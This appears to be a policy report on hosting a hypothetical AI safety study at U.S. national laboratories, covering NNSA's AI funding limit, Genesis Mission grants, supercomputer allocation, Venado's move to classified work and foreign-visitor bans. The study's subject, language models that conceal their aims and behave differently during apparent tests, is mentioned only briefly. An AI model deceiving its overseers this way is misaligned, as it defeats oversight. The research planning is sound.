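Weapons funding is growing, but in December 2025 Congress restricted its use for AI. Congress passed the restriction as section 3117 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. It is now section 6340 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration* (2025), where "the administration" means NNSA.

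Subsection (a) covers NNSA money for AI research and development, for programmes that develop or manage uses of AI, and for the associated computers and infrastructure. This money "may only be used to support the nuclear security missions of the Administration". The limit applies to fiscal year 2026 and every later year unless Congress changes it.

The limit depends on which account funds the work, wherever the researcher is employed. It probably doesn't apply to a Livermore scientist whose whole project is funded by an Office of Science grant, because that grant comes from the Science account. Whether it applies is less certain if the same scientist needs a computer that NNSA buys or maintains. NNSA may have bought the machine with money from before 2026, which the section doesn't cover, but it now pays for electricity and repairs with money that the section does cover.

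The section does not define "nuclear security missions". A lawyer could argue that any good AI research qualifies because it serves NNSA's statutory aim of supporting American science and technology. That would be a bold reading, though, since Congress could have written only "missions" but added "nuclear security".

Under the first paragraph of subsection (b), the limit doesn't prevent another part of the department, or another federal agency, from creating a lasting AI research programme for national security. The paragraph doesn't create or fund such a programme. It also doesn't affect ordinary AI research at Berkeley, because subsection (a) never applied to the Office of Science's money.

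The second paragraph lets a national security AI programme use the resources of NNSA and its laboratories on two conditions. NNSA must provide the help at full cost, including infrastructure and utilities, to an entity outside the Department of Energy. The work must also not interfere with the laboratory's nuclear mission. Including utilities could add a good deal to the price, since large AI computers use so much electricity.

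The Pentagon could use this exception to buy AI research from Livermore, but the Office of Science could not, even at full price, because it is part of the Department of Energy. The Office of Science already spends $51 million a year on research of all kinds at Livermore, and nothing in section 6340 clearly forbids it to spend some of that on AI. But it cannot rely on the exception if the work needs NNSA's own AI computers. It is also unclear whether section 6340 allows the weapons laboratories' civilian projects for Genesis, such as Livermore's work on proteins that capture rare-earth metals, if any NNSA money helps pay for them.

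#### Where the rule came from

AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the text as Congress passed it. Congress first placed the rule in the Atomic Energy Defense Act, and another section of the same law moved it to title 10. The text does not explain why Congress wanted the rule, but the exceptions suggest that lawmakers did not want the nuclear weapons budget to pay for a general national security AI programme that the rest of the government could fund itself.

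The rule became law on 18 December 2025, 24 days after President Trump launched the Genesis Mission. It doesn't mention Genesis, and Congress had begun work on the defence act months before the launch.

Congress also doesn't seem to be in a hurry to revise the limit on AI money. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service compared NNSA provisions in the House and Senate drafts of the next defence act. The provisions cover plutonium production, pay, construction projects and similar matters. One House section would make technical corrections to this part of the law but leave the limit in place.

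#### The example project on NNSA money

To get NNSA funding for its study at Livermore, the team could argue that NNSA plans to use AI in nuclear work and needs to know whether a model is concealing its aims. A sympathetic official could reasonably accept that the study supports a nuclear security mission, particularly if the team tested its tools on a model that NNSA uses.

The team would also find it harder to change direction later, because the law would require it to show a link to nuclear security for each new question.

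Laboratory-directed research is a harder case because section 6340 doesn't mention it. Much of Livermore's pool for this research comes from charges on NNSA's work, so a strict lawyer would treat it as NNSA money and say it needs a nuclear purpose. The department's policy supports that caution, because it forbids laboratories to use the pool to get around a specific limit set by Congress.

A more lenient lawyer would point out that NNSA originally provided the money for weapons work, and that the director, not NNSA, later chose to spend part of it on AI. Congress also requires this pool to exist and has long allowed it to support national security in general. Both readings are reasonable, so until NNSA or Congress settles the matter, a prudent director would ask the team to include a nuclear justification in its proposal.

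#### Testing a model for nuclear-weapons knowledge

NNSA works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so it may pay weapons laboratory staff to test whether a language model gives useful help to someone trying to build a nuclear weapon, and it may buy the computers for the tests. This work fits NNSA's mission so well that a weapons laboratory could build up a substantial AI safety group with this funding, though the group would have little choice of subject and might not be able to publish its results.

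#### Work for an outside agency

If the Department of Commerce offered to pay Livermore the full cost of testing whether new AI models could help criminals attack power stations, the exception appears to cover the work. The customer is outside the Department of Energy, the subject is national security, and Livermore can refuse the work if it would delay a nuclear project. However, the exception protects "enduring" programmes. A one-year contract might count as an activity within one, but a single test unconnected to any programme might not.

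Suppose the Department of Education offers to pay Livermore to study whether AI tutors mislead their pupils. The exception probably doesn't apply, because the study is hard to call national security work. But the limit in subsection (a) may not apply either, because the money isn't NNSA's. Whether it does might depend on whether the study used computers that NNSA maintains. The same would be true of the example project if a charity paid for it, since the exception allows any "entity" outside the Department of Energy to be the customer but still requires a national security purpose.

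Even if these doubts never reach a court, a lawyer at the contractor or the field office can hold up an agreement for months while asking headquarters for advice. An outside customer that can choose any laboratory could avoid the legal question by going to Berkeley or Argonne.

### Genesis and the rest of the science budget

The Office of Science can pay for AI research with no connection to nuclear security. But its money is less dependable in one way, because officials can move it between scientific subjects. In the past year they have moved a good deal of it towards Genesis.

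Zhang reported that the department announced $320 million in December 2025 for scientific AI projects, largely at national laboratories. *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that the department offered another $293 million the following spring, while agencies leading AI work faced large budget cuts. Small Phase I awards last nine months, and Phase II awards provide $6 million to $15 million over three years.

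In October 2026 the Department of Energy chose 12 more Phase II projects and six in Phase I for the Genesis Mission, bringing the first year's total to 297, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) puts the new Phase II awards at $159 million, an average of about $13 million each. Three years of funding on that scale would be ample for the example project if its subject fitted one of the Mission's challenges.

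#### The dispute over diverted grants

Many scientists think the money for this is coming from other research. When the department created separate offices for AI and fusion in late 2025, the journalist Adrian Cho reported fears that the Office of Science would shrink to whatever was left over. After a later reorganisation of the physics programmes, every physicist who spoke to ScienceInsider, the news service of the journal *Science*, expected those programmes to lose money to Genesis. Nuclear physicists were particularly worried because theirs is one of the smaller fields.

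*The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research*, a post on Granted AI's commercial blog, makes the bluntest accusation but is a weaker source. It argued that Genesis had no new appropriation and displaced other research by drawing on the existing Office of Science budget.

In an interview a year after the Genesis Mission began, Under Secretary Gil disputed reports that the Office of Science was diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). He told Wilkinson the same month that "we are limited by funding" and that winning more from Congress was the highest priority.

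Some displacement is hard to avoid when a budget is roughly level, because money for new awards has to come from existing work, and expiring grants are the easiest source. In July 2026 Gil announced that more than $250 million for the first research awards would come from the department's own budget, according to AIP. That equals about 3% of the Office of Science's yearly budget. But part of the $250 million may have gone to AI projects the department was already planning, as some of the December 2025 money apparently did. Gil could fairly object to the word "diverting" for that part. Settling the matter would require comparing how many grants each science programme renewed before and after Genesis began.

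The administration's plans for 2027 give the critics a better argument. It proposed cutting $1.1 billion from the Office of Science and giving $1.2 billion to a new, separate office for AI and quantum technology. The effect would be much like a direct transfer, even if no official intended one. Both chambers of Congress rejected the new office's budget, according to Wilkinson.

House appropriators support the Genesis Mission but have asked for more detail about its costs and the infrastructure it needs, the American Geophysical Union noted in June (AGU, 2026). The Senate draft recommends a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. If the ceiling survives, it will limit how much money officials can move from other science to Genesis. The safety team would benefit only if its own grant came from outside Genesis.

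#### Contributions from companies

Private companies have promised Genesis a combined $2.5 billion, according to Wilkinson. That is five times the Senate's ceiling, and it is coming largely as computing time, access to AI models and tokens (the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use). Gil has recruited about 70 organisations to the consortium that supports the Mission. Around 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion between them.

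These contributions are worth less to the example project than one would expect from the totals. Computing time is useful, but it can't pay salaries. Tokens let the team query a company's model but don't give it access to the weights, which it needs. A donor can also withdraw its help more easily than Congress can cancel an appropriation. That would especially worry a team that had just found a donor's model concealing its aims.

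## Who gets time on the supercomputers

A research team can win time on an Office of Science laboratory's supercomputer without joining the laboratory or receiving money from it. Outside scientists judge the team's proposal, and the time is free if the team plans to publish. The weapons laboratories don't run a comparable competition for their largest computers, which are on classified networks.

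A modern supercomputer consists of thousands of computers, called nodes, that work together over a fast network. Most nodes contain several graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run language models. The laboratories measure time in node-hours, so a project that runs on 100 nodes for ten hours uses 1,000 node-hours.

### How an outsider applies to a Science laboratory

#### INCITE

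The largest competition is INCITE, short for Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment. It distributes up to 60% of the available time on Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne, two of the fastest computers in the world. Researchers from any country can apply, whether they work in universities, companies, laboratories or government, and regardless of who funds them. The 2026 winners include teams led from the University of Melbourne and the Weizmann Institute in Israel.

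Applicants for time in 2027 could submit proposals from 8 April to 15 June 2026. According to INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*, they have 15 pages to explain why the research matters, what they will do and how well their software runs on the machine. A team without performance data can first ask the laboratory's computing centre for a small amount of start-up time, which the centre's director can grant at any time of year.

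Panels of international experts, one for each discipline, then judge the proposals' scientific merit. Staff at the two computing centres separately check whether each team is ready to use the machine well. A committee of the centres' managers picks the winners from the panels' rankings, giving most weight to potential impact. The committee aims to announce its choices in November so that projects can start in January, but nobody can log in until their institution has signed a user agreement.

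The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2026) reports that 75 of 143 proposals, just over half, won time for 2026. The programme sets aside 10% of its time for researchers within ten years of their doctorate, and 14 such researchers won awards.

Awards last up to three years, and each year reviewers check whether the team has met its milestones and whether the project's scope has changed. The team in the example project could therefore pursue its discovery about models that hide their aims only during apparent tests, but would have to defend the change in scope at the next review.

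#### ALCC

Officials in Washington have more influence over the second competition, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), named after the Advanced Scientific Computing Research office. The ALCC distributes between 10 and 30% of the time on Frontier, Aurora, an older Argonne machine called Polaris, and Perlmutter at Berkeley. Applicants don't need the department's sponsorship, but according to the DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals*, a group of the department's programme managers makes the final selection and considers national and departmental priorities as well as the quality of the research.

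ALCC is somewhat quicker than INCITE. For the year that began in July 2026, proposals were due in late January and decisions in late May. But twice during the year the programme takes back a percentage of the hours that projects haven't used and gives them to others. A safety team could lose hours this way if it trains its models in the first month, spends four months working out what they have learned, and then needs the machine again.

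#### Berkeley's own process

Berkeley's computing centre, the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center, runs a yearly process that allocates most of the computing time on Perlmutter. Programme managers in the Office of Science divide this time among projects that serve their own research programmes. A researcher without a grant from the office can apply, but a programme manager still has to agree that the work is relevant. The centre's director allocates a smaller reserve.

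This arrangement is convenient for a team that already has a grant from Advanced Scientific Computing Research, because the office that pays its salaries can also give it computing time. A team funded by a charity would probably do better with INCITE, where no programme manager has to take on the project.

#### The National AI Research Resource pilot

The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research, launched the National AI Research Resource pilot in January 2024 with the Department of Energy and other partners. The pilot gives researchers at American institutions access to computers, data and AI models from government and companies. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of its first priorities, so it fits the subject of the example project better than the other programmes do.

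The department contributed time on Summit, an Oak Ridge supercomputer that it retired later in 2024, and on experimental AI machines at Argonne. Eight of the first 35 projects used the department's systems. Laboratory staff have also received computing through the pilot. For example, Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes an award of Nvidia computing to train models on images of the Earth.

The pilot's future is uncertain, so a safety group that needs computers for ten years can't plan around it. Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* that Congress had neither fully authorised nor fully funded a permanent version. The same was true of FASST, a proposed Department of Energy programme for AI in science and security. They wanted Congress to fund both, because the research resource would serve AI researchers of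 every kind while FASST would concentrate on the department's own problems.

### Free time for published work

The Office of Science doesn't charge outside users of its facilities if they intend to publish their results in the open literature. Users who want to keep their results private must pay the full cost of the time they use. At INCITE, these users go through the same peer review as everyone else and then sign a separate agreement for proprietary work. Winners who publish must acknowledge the programme and the computing centre in their papers, and every project leader submits regular progress reports.

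A project doesn't become proprietary just because it uses someone else's confidential material. The example project's team could borrow a closed model's weights from an AI company, study them on Frontier for free and publish its findings, if the company agreed to publication. The team would have to declare the weights in advance and arrange suitable protection for them. ALCC applicants also answer questions about proprietary information, export controls and private data, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information*.

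The pricing rule gives both the host and the researchers a reason to favour publication, which is useful for open safety research. But it is a fairly weak protection, because a team that intended to publish when it applied won't normally be billed if it later quietly drops an embarrassing result.

### How much time the example project needs

A rough calculation shows which of these programmes would suit the example project. Assume that the open-weight model has 70 billion weights, and that the team trains 50 altered copies of it on a billion tokens of text each. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, so one copy needs:

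6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations

A Frontier GPU might perform 120 trillion operations a second on this kind of work, about a third of its theoretical maximum. At that speed, it would take roughly 1,000 hours to train one copy, so fifty copies would take 50,000 GPU-hours. Questioning the copies and recording their internal activity might take another 100,000. A sensible allowance for failed and repeated runs doubles the total to 300,000 GPU-hours. A Frontier node has four GPUs, so the team needs 75,000 node-hours. That is a month on 100 nodes, or about eight hours on the whole of Frontier.

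This request is too small for INCITE. The programme expects to award between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours per project on each machine, and it warns that a request below a fifth of the average award may be too small. The cut-off would therefore be at least 100,000 node-hours. INCITE makes an exception for computer science projects that need a large part of the machine for a short time, but the team doesn't need that.

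ALCC is a better fit. *Department of Energy Awards 38 Million Node-Hours of Computing Time* (DOE Office of Science, 2025) reports that ALCC's 2025 round gave over 38 million node-hours to 56 projects. That is an average of about 680,000 each, although the amount of computing in a node-hour varies by machine. Some awards were much smaller, including 100,000 node-hours on Aurora for an AI tool that helps design nuclear reactors. The example project would use 0.4% of ALCC's 20 million node-hours on Frontier for the year beginning in July 2026. On Perlmutter, whose GPU nodes would do this work at roughly the same speed, it would use 6% of ALCC's share.

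The estimate depends heavily on the size of the model. With 400 billion weights, all of them active for every token, the same plan would take about 430,000 node-hours, close to the bottom of INCITE's range. A team that examined existing models without training any could do its work with far fewer than 75,000 node-hours.

The free computing time is probably worth little compared with the cost of staff. Renting newer and faster GPUs for the 70-billion-weight version would probably cost a few hundred thousand dollars, while six researchers at a national laboratory might cost $3 million a year. A public body that can afford to set up a whole research group could buy this much computing elsewhere, so it shouldn't accept poor terms on publication to get it free. A university team without a large grant, however, might not be able to do the project without the free computing time.

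### Awards close to AI safety

None of the more than 70 fact sheets on INCITE's 2026 awards describes a study of AI safety or of interpretability for its own sake (INCITE, 2026). Only two of the projects are listed under computer science. One tests a method for quantum computers, and the other is AuroraGPT, Argonne's effort to build language models for scientists. AuroraGPT won 3 million node-hours on Aurora and 75,000 on Polaris, one of the year's largest awards. In 2025 it received 770,000 node-hours on Aurora and 150,000 on Polaris, according to Argonne National Laboratory.

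AuroraGPT's team plans to train "aligned" chat models. Here the word seems to refer to the ordinary process of teaching a model to follow instructions and give useful answers, whereas in safety research alignment often means making sure that a system's aims match those of its designers.

The word "trustworthy" in the award lists can be just as misleading. An Oak Ridge team won 650,000 Frontier node-hours for a trustworthy AI model of turbulence, and another won 780,000 the year before for trustworthy modelling of molten salts. Both projects aim for accurate predictions about physical systems and do not study whether an AI system might deceive its users.

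A medical project comes somewhat closer to AI safety research. Researchers at Berkeley and Oak Ridge have 700,000 node-hours on Frontier and 100,000 on Aurora to train language models on the health records of millions of veterans, partly to identify patients at risk of suicide. They also plan to develop ways to explain the models' conclusions to doctors. The DOE Office of Science's *2025 ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Award* (2025) includes 160,000 GPU node-hours on Perlmutter for Theseus, a scientific assistant that is supposed to reason about its own uncertainty and connect to verified knowledge.

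Other awards show that the programmes will grant time for the kind of computing a safety team does. An Oak Ridge group has 750,000 Frontier node-hours to adapt Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight language model with 400 billion weights, to biology. It intends to release the results for scientific use. A University of Maryland project was about AI itself rather than its use in another science. In 2024 the team won 600,000 node-hours on Frontier, and smaller amounts on Aurora and Polaris, to train new kinds of neural network and make them openly available, according to HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects*.

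A safety team applying to INCITE would have few precedents to cite. This doesn't show that reviewers dislike safety research, because INCITE doesn't publish the proposals it rejects, and perhaps hardly anyone has applied, since many safety projects are too small for the program. INCITE's instructions also recommend the department's report on AI for science as a guide to explaining why an AI proposal matters, and a study of concealment in language models doesn't obviously count as AI for science.

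### Computers at the weapons laboratories

NNSA buys its largest computers for the weapons programme, and the three laboratories share them. Laboratory teams propose big calculations for periods of several months, and managers from the laboratories and NNSA rank the proposals mainly by their importance to the nuclear stockpile. Users need a security clearance and a work-related reason for access. A university team can't apply on its own.

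The most powerful of these machines is El Capitan at Livermore, which ranked first in the world on the TOP500 list in October 2025. Livermore also has Tuolumne, an unclassified machine of the same design with about a tenth of El Capitan's capacity. Livermore's scientists compete for time on Tuolumne through the laboratory's own programmes, and outside researchers usually get access by working with a Livermore scientist. A safety team at Livermore could use Tuolumne for publishable work, though lawyers might ask whether the limit on NNSA's AI spending covers a computer that NNSA helps to run.

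At least one group has already studied language models there. Harshitha Menon, a computer scientist at Livermore, leads a team from several institutions that tests how well these models write software for supercomputers. The team began on Tuolumne and then won 700,000 node-hours through ALCC, split among Frontier, Aurora and Perlmutter, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

Like Menon's team, other groups from the weapons laboratories use the Science laboratories' machines. Mitchell Wood of Sandia won 1 million node-hours on Frontier for 2026, plus time on Aurora and Polaris, to study materials for fusion reactors. A group led from Livermore has 1.6 million node-hours across Frontier and Aurora for a detailed model of the atmosphere. A safety group at a weapons laboratory could apply for the same computers as a group at Berkeley, under the same rules. Computing time is therefore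 a weak reason for choosing one kind of host over the other, unless the group wants to work on a classified machine.

### Venado's move to a classified network

Los Alamos opened a supercomputer called Venado in April 2024. The computer company HPE built it with 2,560 Nvidia chips that each combine an ordinary processor with a GPU, which made it well suited to AI. For about a year, researchers used it for open science, including work on new materials, DNA and disease, and the electricity grid.

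On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced a partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI would install its latest reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer, which would move to a classified network where researchers from all three weapons laboratories would share it. The move was under way by May. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model for national security research. The planned uses included studying how plutonium ages and making sure safeguards against biological threats work.

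Mark Chadwick, who leads simulation and computation at Los Alamos, stated that "the plan for Venado has always been to move it to the secure network" and that the move had "happened quickly" because AI was advancing so fast (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science*, 2025). Los Alamos rejects the account that a weapons agency took over a public scientific resource as soon as AI became valuable, although the move could look that way to someone who had hoped to use Venado for open research.

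The machine's owners made these statements after the decision. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025) also describes the move as planned from the start, but its wording is almost identical to the laboratory's, so it isn't independent confirmation. A schedule or contract from before April 2024 would be better evidence.

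The history of other NNSA machines supports Chadwick, however. Roadrunner at Los Alamos ran open science projects before it moved to classified work around the end of 2009. Livermore did the same with Sequoia, which moved in 2013, and Sierra, which moved in early 2019. Scientists also modelled tsunamis and rocket exhaust on El Capitan during a few months of open research before it moved in 2025. Venado's open year was, if anything, longer than usual. An open phase lets staff use software that isn't secret to find faults in a new machine, and lets outside scientists run calculations they otherwise couldn't.

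The move was therefore probably a scheduled handover that the arrival of useful reasoning models brought forward. There is no sign that Los Alamos broke a promise to outside users. Even so, if the example project's team had started its 18-month study on Venado in January 2025, it would have lost the machine within months, and its Chinese member could not have followed the machine onto the classified network. An outside team using an NNSA computer needs a written commitment to unclassified access for the length of the project, even if the computer is open today.

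Los Alamos planned a replacement for Venado. In August 2025 it expected to install another AI machine, dedicated to basic science, in 2026. Two months later it announced that a machine called Vision would take over Venado's scientific work, starting in 2027. If these are the same machine, the laboratory will have gone about two years without an open AI computer of Venado's class.

### The new machines and who will control them

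In the last week of October 2025, the department announced nine new supercomputers (Zhang 2025, *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs*). The table shows the plans at that time for the six main ones.

| Machine | Laboratory | Companies | Planned start | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Los Alamos | HPE, Nvidia | 2027 | Assessing nuclear weapons without test explosions |
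| Vision | Los Alamos | HPE, Nvidia | 2027 | Research on materials, nuclear science, energy and national security |
| Equinox | Argonne | Oracle, Nvidia | 2026 | AI for scientific experiments |
| Solstice | Argonne | Oracle, Nvidia | No date given | The same, on the largest AI machine at any of the laboratories |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE | Early 2026 | Fusion, fission, materials and quantum science |
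| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE | 2028 | Simulation and training AI models for science |

Argonne will also get Minerva and Tara, which will concentrate on AI prediction, and Janus, for training people to use AI and supercomputers.

NNSA will control Mission, which replaces Crossroads, a machine used for weapons calculations. Vision is meant for unclassified research, but Los Alamos will decide who uses it, and outsiders will probably need a partner at the laboratory, as they do on Tuolumne. They should also ask how long Vision will stay unclassified, since Venado was moved to a classified network.

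Discovery, which will be much faster than Frontier, will belong to the same computing centre, so INCITE and ALCC will most likely distribute time on it. Control of Equinox, Solstice and Lux is less clear. A department official said companies would supply machines and money for the Oak Ridge systems and share the computing power with the government. The department said public and private investment at Oak Ridge would total more than $1 billion, but Zhang could not find out how much would come from the companies at any of the three sites.

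INCITE's call for 2027 covers only Frontier and Aurora. ALCC's call for the year starting in July 2026 covers those two plus Polaris and Perlmutter. Neither call includes Equinox or Lux, the two AI machines due to start in 2026. The Genesis Mission needs large AI computers for its shared platform, and its managers could reasonably claim much of the government's time on both machines.

Genesis could also reduce the time available on the older machines. INCITE's share is capped at 60% but has no guaranteed minimum. ALCC's selectors must consider national priorities, so they can favour Genesis projects without changing the rules. Any reduction would probably be gradual, unlike the loss of Venado, and a team asking for 75,000 node-hours would be easy to fit in. But the team would compete with projects that help the department deliver its most prominent programme.

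## Security rules and who may enter

A researcher can spend a whole career at Berkeley without a security clearance, but many staff at Livermore need one to reach their desks. The example project involves no secrets, so the team would work mostly in unclassified areas at either laboratory. The security rules would still affect its daily work, and they largely determine whether its Chinese member can take part.

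### Daily life at a weapons laboratory

Staff who work with nuclear weapons secrets need a Q clearance, the Department of Energy's rough equivalent of top secret. Applicants normally have to be American citizens. Federal investigators look into an applicant's finances, criminal record, drug use and foreign relatives, and interview people who know the applicant. This often takes months. A lower clearance, called L, covers less sensitive secrets.

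A badge shows its holder's clearance and determines which zones the holder may enter. In zones for classified work, staff leave their phones outside, lock up documents when they leave the room, and escort any visitor without a clearance. Secret files stay on networks with no connection to the internet. Moving even a harmless file from one of these networks to an ordinary computer requires a formal check, so software that a Livermore colleague wrote on the classified side would have to pass one before the team could use it.

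Cleared staff must also report foreign travel, close contacts with foreign citizens, arrests and serious debts. In December 2025 Congress added lie-detector tests for suspects in the department's counterintelligence investigations, as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied Livermore's weapons scientists in the late 1980s and described them in *Nuclear Rites* (1996). New recruits worked in open areas while investigators checked their backgrounds, and getting a clearance marked their acceptance into the group. The scientists couldn't discuss their work with their families, which drew them closer to their colleagues and to the laboratory. Livermore does more open research now, but a safety researcher without a clearance would still be an outsider to much of the laboratory and might never learn that someone in the next building was working on the same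 problem.

In 2002 a commission led by John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defence, examined science and security across the Department of Energy's laboratories. It found distrust between scientists and security staff, and advised the department to concentrate on its most serious risks.

### Screening at a Science laboratory

Berkeley does no classified research. Its staff show a badge at the gate and can then go to most places their safety training covers. Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest do some classified work, so they also have restricted areas and cleared staff, but a researcher who uses only Oak Ridge's open computing centre does not need to enter the restricted areas.

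Foreign citizens need advance approval at every national laboratory. A staff member acts as host and records the visitor's passport details, employer, research subject, and the buildings and computers the visitor will use. Laboratory specialists then look for security, export-control and counterintelligence problems. The FBI and intelligence agencies also run record checks on some visitors, particularly citizens of countries the department considers sensitive. Remote users of the supercomputers need approval too, so winning time on Frontier doesn't guarantee that every member of a team can log in.

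The export-control check exists because showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can legally count as exporting it to that person's country. Published code and freely available model weights generally fall outside these controls, so most of the example project should pass easily.

The department's risk matrix is a less predictable obstacle. It limits the access of citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to certain technologies. The department doesn't publish the matrix, so the team would have to ask the laboratory whether it covers any of the planned work. Department rules also forbid laboratory employees to take part in talent recruitment programmes run by those four governments.

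Paul Dabbar, under secretary for science in the first Trump administration, thinks this system leaves too much to the judgement of career officials and laboratory employees. According to MeriTalk, he told a Senate hearing in February 2025 that only under secretaries should be able to authorise hiring people from high-risk countries, or visits and meetings with them. That would make the rules more consistent, but it would also send a small safety group's routine request to one of the department's busiest officials, whereas people who understand the research can usually decide now.

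### After a breach

In July 2004 Los Alamos could not find two computer disks that its records listed as classified. That month a laser injured a student's eye. The laboratory's director, Pete Nanos, stopped almost all work, and some groups took months to restart fully. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed. The Government Accountability Office could not establish the shutdown's total cost, but estimates ranged from about $120 million to $370 million.

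Two years later, police investigating drugs found classified Los Alamos documents in a trailer home. The Department of Energy fined the University of California $3 million, and in January 2007 the Secretary of Energy dismissed NNSA's Administrator, Linton Brooks, after a series of security failures. Gusterson argued in 2011 that repeated crackdowns and a change of contractor had damaged morale at Los Alamos and made its scientists more cautious.

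Science laboratories also shut down systems after a breach. In April 2011 Oak Ridge cut its connection to the internet for several days after staff opened a fraudulent email and intruders stole some data. There are too few cases to tell which kind of laboratory is interrupted more often. But a breach at a weapons laboratory is more likely to involve nuclear secrets and bring in Congress, and the 2004 shutdown also stopped groups that had never handled classified disks. A similar shutdown could delay the example project by half a year.

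### The ban at weapons laboratories

Since 15 April 2025, the weapons laboratories have had to keep citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea out of areas closed to the public. Congress passed the ban in December 2024, and it is now section 6222 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*. The section also covers nuclear weapons factories and sites that support naval reactors. It does not define "agent", so it may be unclear whether the ban applies to a citizen of another country who works for a Chinese state institute.

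Section 6222 exempts American citizens and lawful permanent residents. If the example project's Chinese member has a green card, the section doesn't keep that person out of Livermore, although the laboratory can still refuse entry for other reasons. A Chinese citizen on a student or work visa is not exempt, even after ten years in the country.

The Secretary of Energy can waive the ban for an individual, but must certify four things to Congress at least 30 days before the visit. Admitting the person must serve US national security interests, and the visitor must not see classified or restricted data. NNSA or the department must have consulted other agencies about the risks, and a background review must have found no previously unreported ties to the military or intelligence services of any of the four countries. A Secretary might do this for a foreign official whose visit matters to an arms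 control agreement, but seems very unlikely to do it for a graduate student who wants to study a language model.

Citizens of other countries on the department's sensitive countries list may enter after a background review. That list has included India, Israel and Taiwan, and the department added South Korea in early 2025. Congress would like the reviews to take no more than 15 days, but the law doesn't require it. Other foreign members of the team could therefore face delays even though the ban doesn't apply to them.

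#### Sites with both open and secret work

The ban covers a facility, or part of one, that "directly supports" NNSA's work. The law leaves officials free to admit anyone to a part of the site that isn't directly associated with that work or directly funded to do it.

Livermore's National Ignition Facility is an obvious problem for the ban because it serves both basic physics and the weapons programme. Ambrose (2024) noted in *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* that the explanation Congress published with the law specifically allows officials to divide such facilities when deciding which areas the ban covers.

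The exemption might help the example project. Livermore and Sandia share an open campus in California, outside the high-security fence, for work with companies and universities. An office there that does only civilian research seems a good candidate. But if NNSA paid for the team's study, the office would be directly funded to do NNSA's work and would probably lose the exemption. The team would do better to use Office of Science money and to get a written decision on the office's exemption before anyone moved in.

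#### Remote login

Section 6222 forbids officials to "admit" people to areas of a facility. This most naturally refers to physical entry, so the section doesn't clearly stop a Chinese citizen in a university office from using an unclassified Livermore computer. The laboratory would still have to approve the account under the department's ordinary screening rules, and could easily refuse, since security officers may not want to give computer access to someone they have kept out of a building.

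### The reasons for the ban and the objections

Representative Doug Lamborn of Colorado led the effort in the House. His *Amendment to H.R. 4394, as Reported* (October 2023) proposed barring citizens of every country on the sensitive list from the weapons laboratories' non-public areas. By June 2024 the House defence bill had a narrower ban on Chinese and Russian citizens.

The Biden administration objected to that version, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors goes too far* (2024). The administration argued that the department already screened visitors and protected its secrets, and that a ban would severely limit discussions with Chinese and Russian experts on preventing the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

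The final law partly answers this objection. It exempts international nuclear inspectors, although The Washington Times reported that the ban applied to them. It also exempts exchanges on nonproliferation and counterterrorism under treaties and other binding agreements. But an informal meeting between American and Chinese researchers about dangerous AI models would not normally come under such an agreement.

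Supporters of a ban argue that China uses visits and jobs at the laboratories to obtain technology and recruit scientists. They also point out that Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with Chinese intelligence services, wherever they live. Screening can uncover a visitor's past military ties, but it can't predict whether an honest scientist will later come under pressure.

Some evidence suggests that China has recruited scientists from Los Alamos. In 2020 Turab Lookman, a Los Alamos scientist, pleaded guilty to lying about an application to China's Thousand Talents programme. In 2022 the security company Strider Technologies identified at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and later returned to China to do research, some of it with military uses. Fifteen of them had been permanent staff.

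Strider's count is good evidence that China recruits people with experience at American laboratories. It is weaker evidence of theft, since most of the scientists had been visitors or postdoctoral researchers, who often go home when their appointments end. Strider also sells services for dealing with this kind of threat. Lookman was a naturalised American citizen, so a ban based on citizenship wouldn't have kept him out.

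The case for a ban is much stronger at a weapons laboratory, where a visitor might meet people who know how to build a warhead. Berkeley has no nuclear secrets. A dishonest visitor there could still copy an unpublished result or a company's private data, but preventing that hardly justifies keeping thousands of people out. A ban would help the example project even less, because the project plans to make its code public.

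### Attempts to extend the ban to all 17 laboratories

In 2024 Senator Marco Rubio proposed a similar ban for all 17 national laboratories. Congress did not adopt it, but Ambrose reported that the final act updated the screening of foreign visitors at all 17 laboratories. Republicans have since tried to extend the ban in two other ways, which would affect the example project differently.

#### The GATE Act

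Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act in March 2025, and Representative Pat Harrigan introduced a House version in August 2026. Harrigan's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2026) would bar citizens of the same four countries, plus Cuba, from every national laboratory, but would exempt permanent residents.

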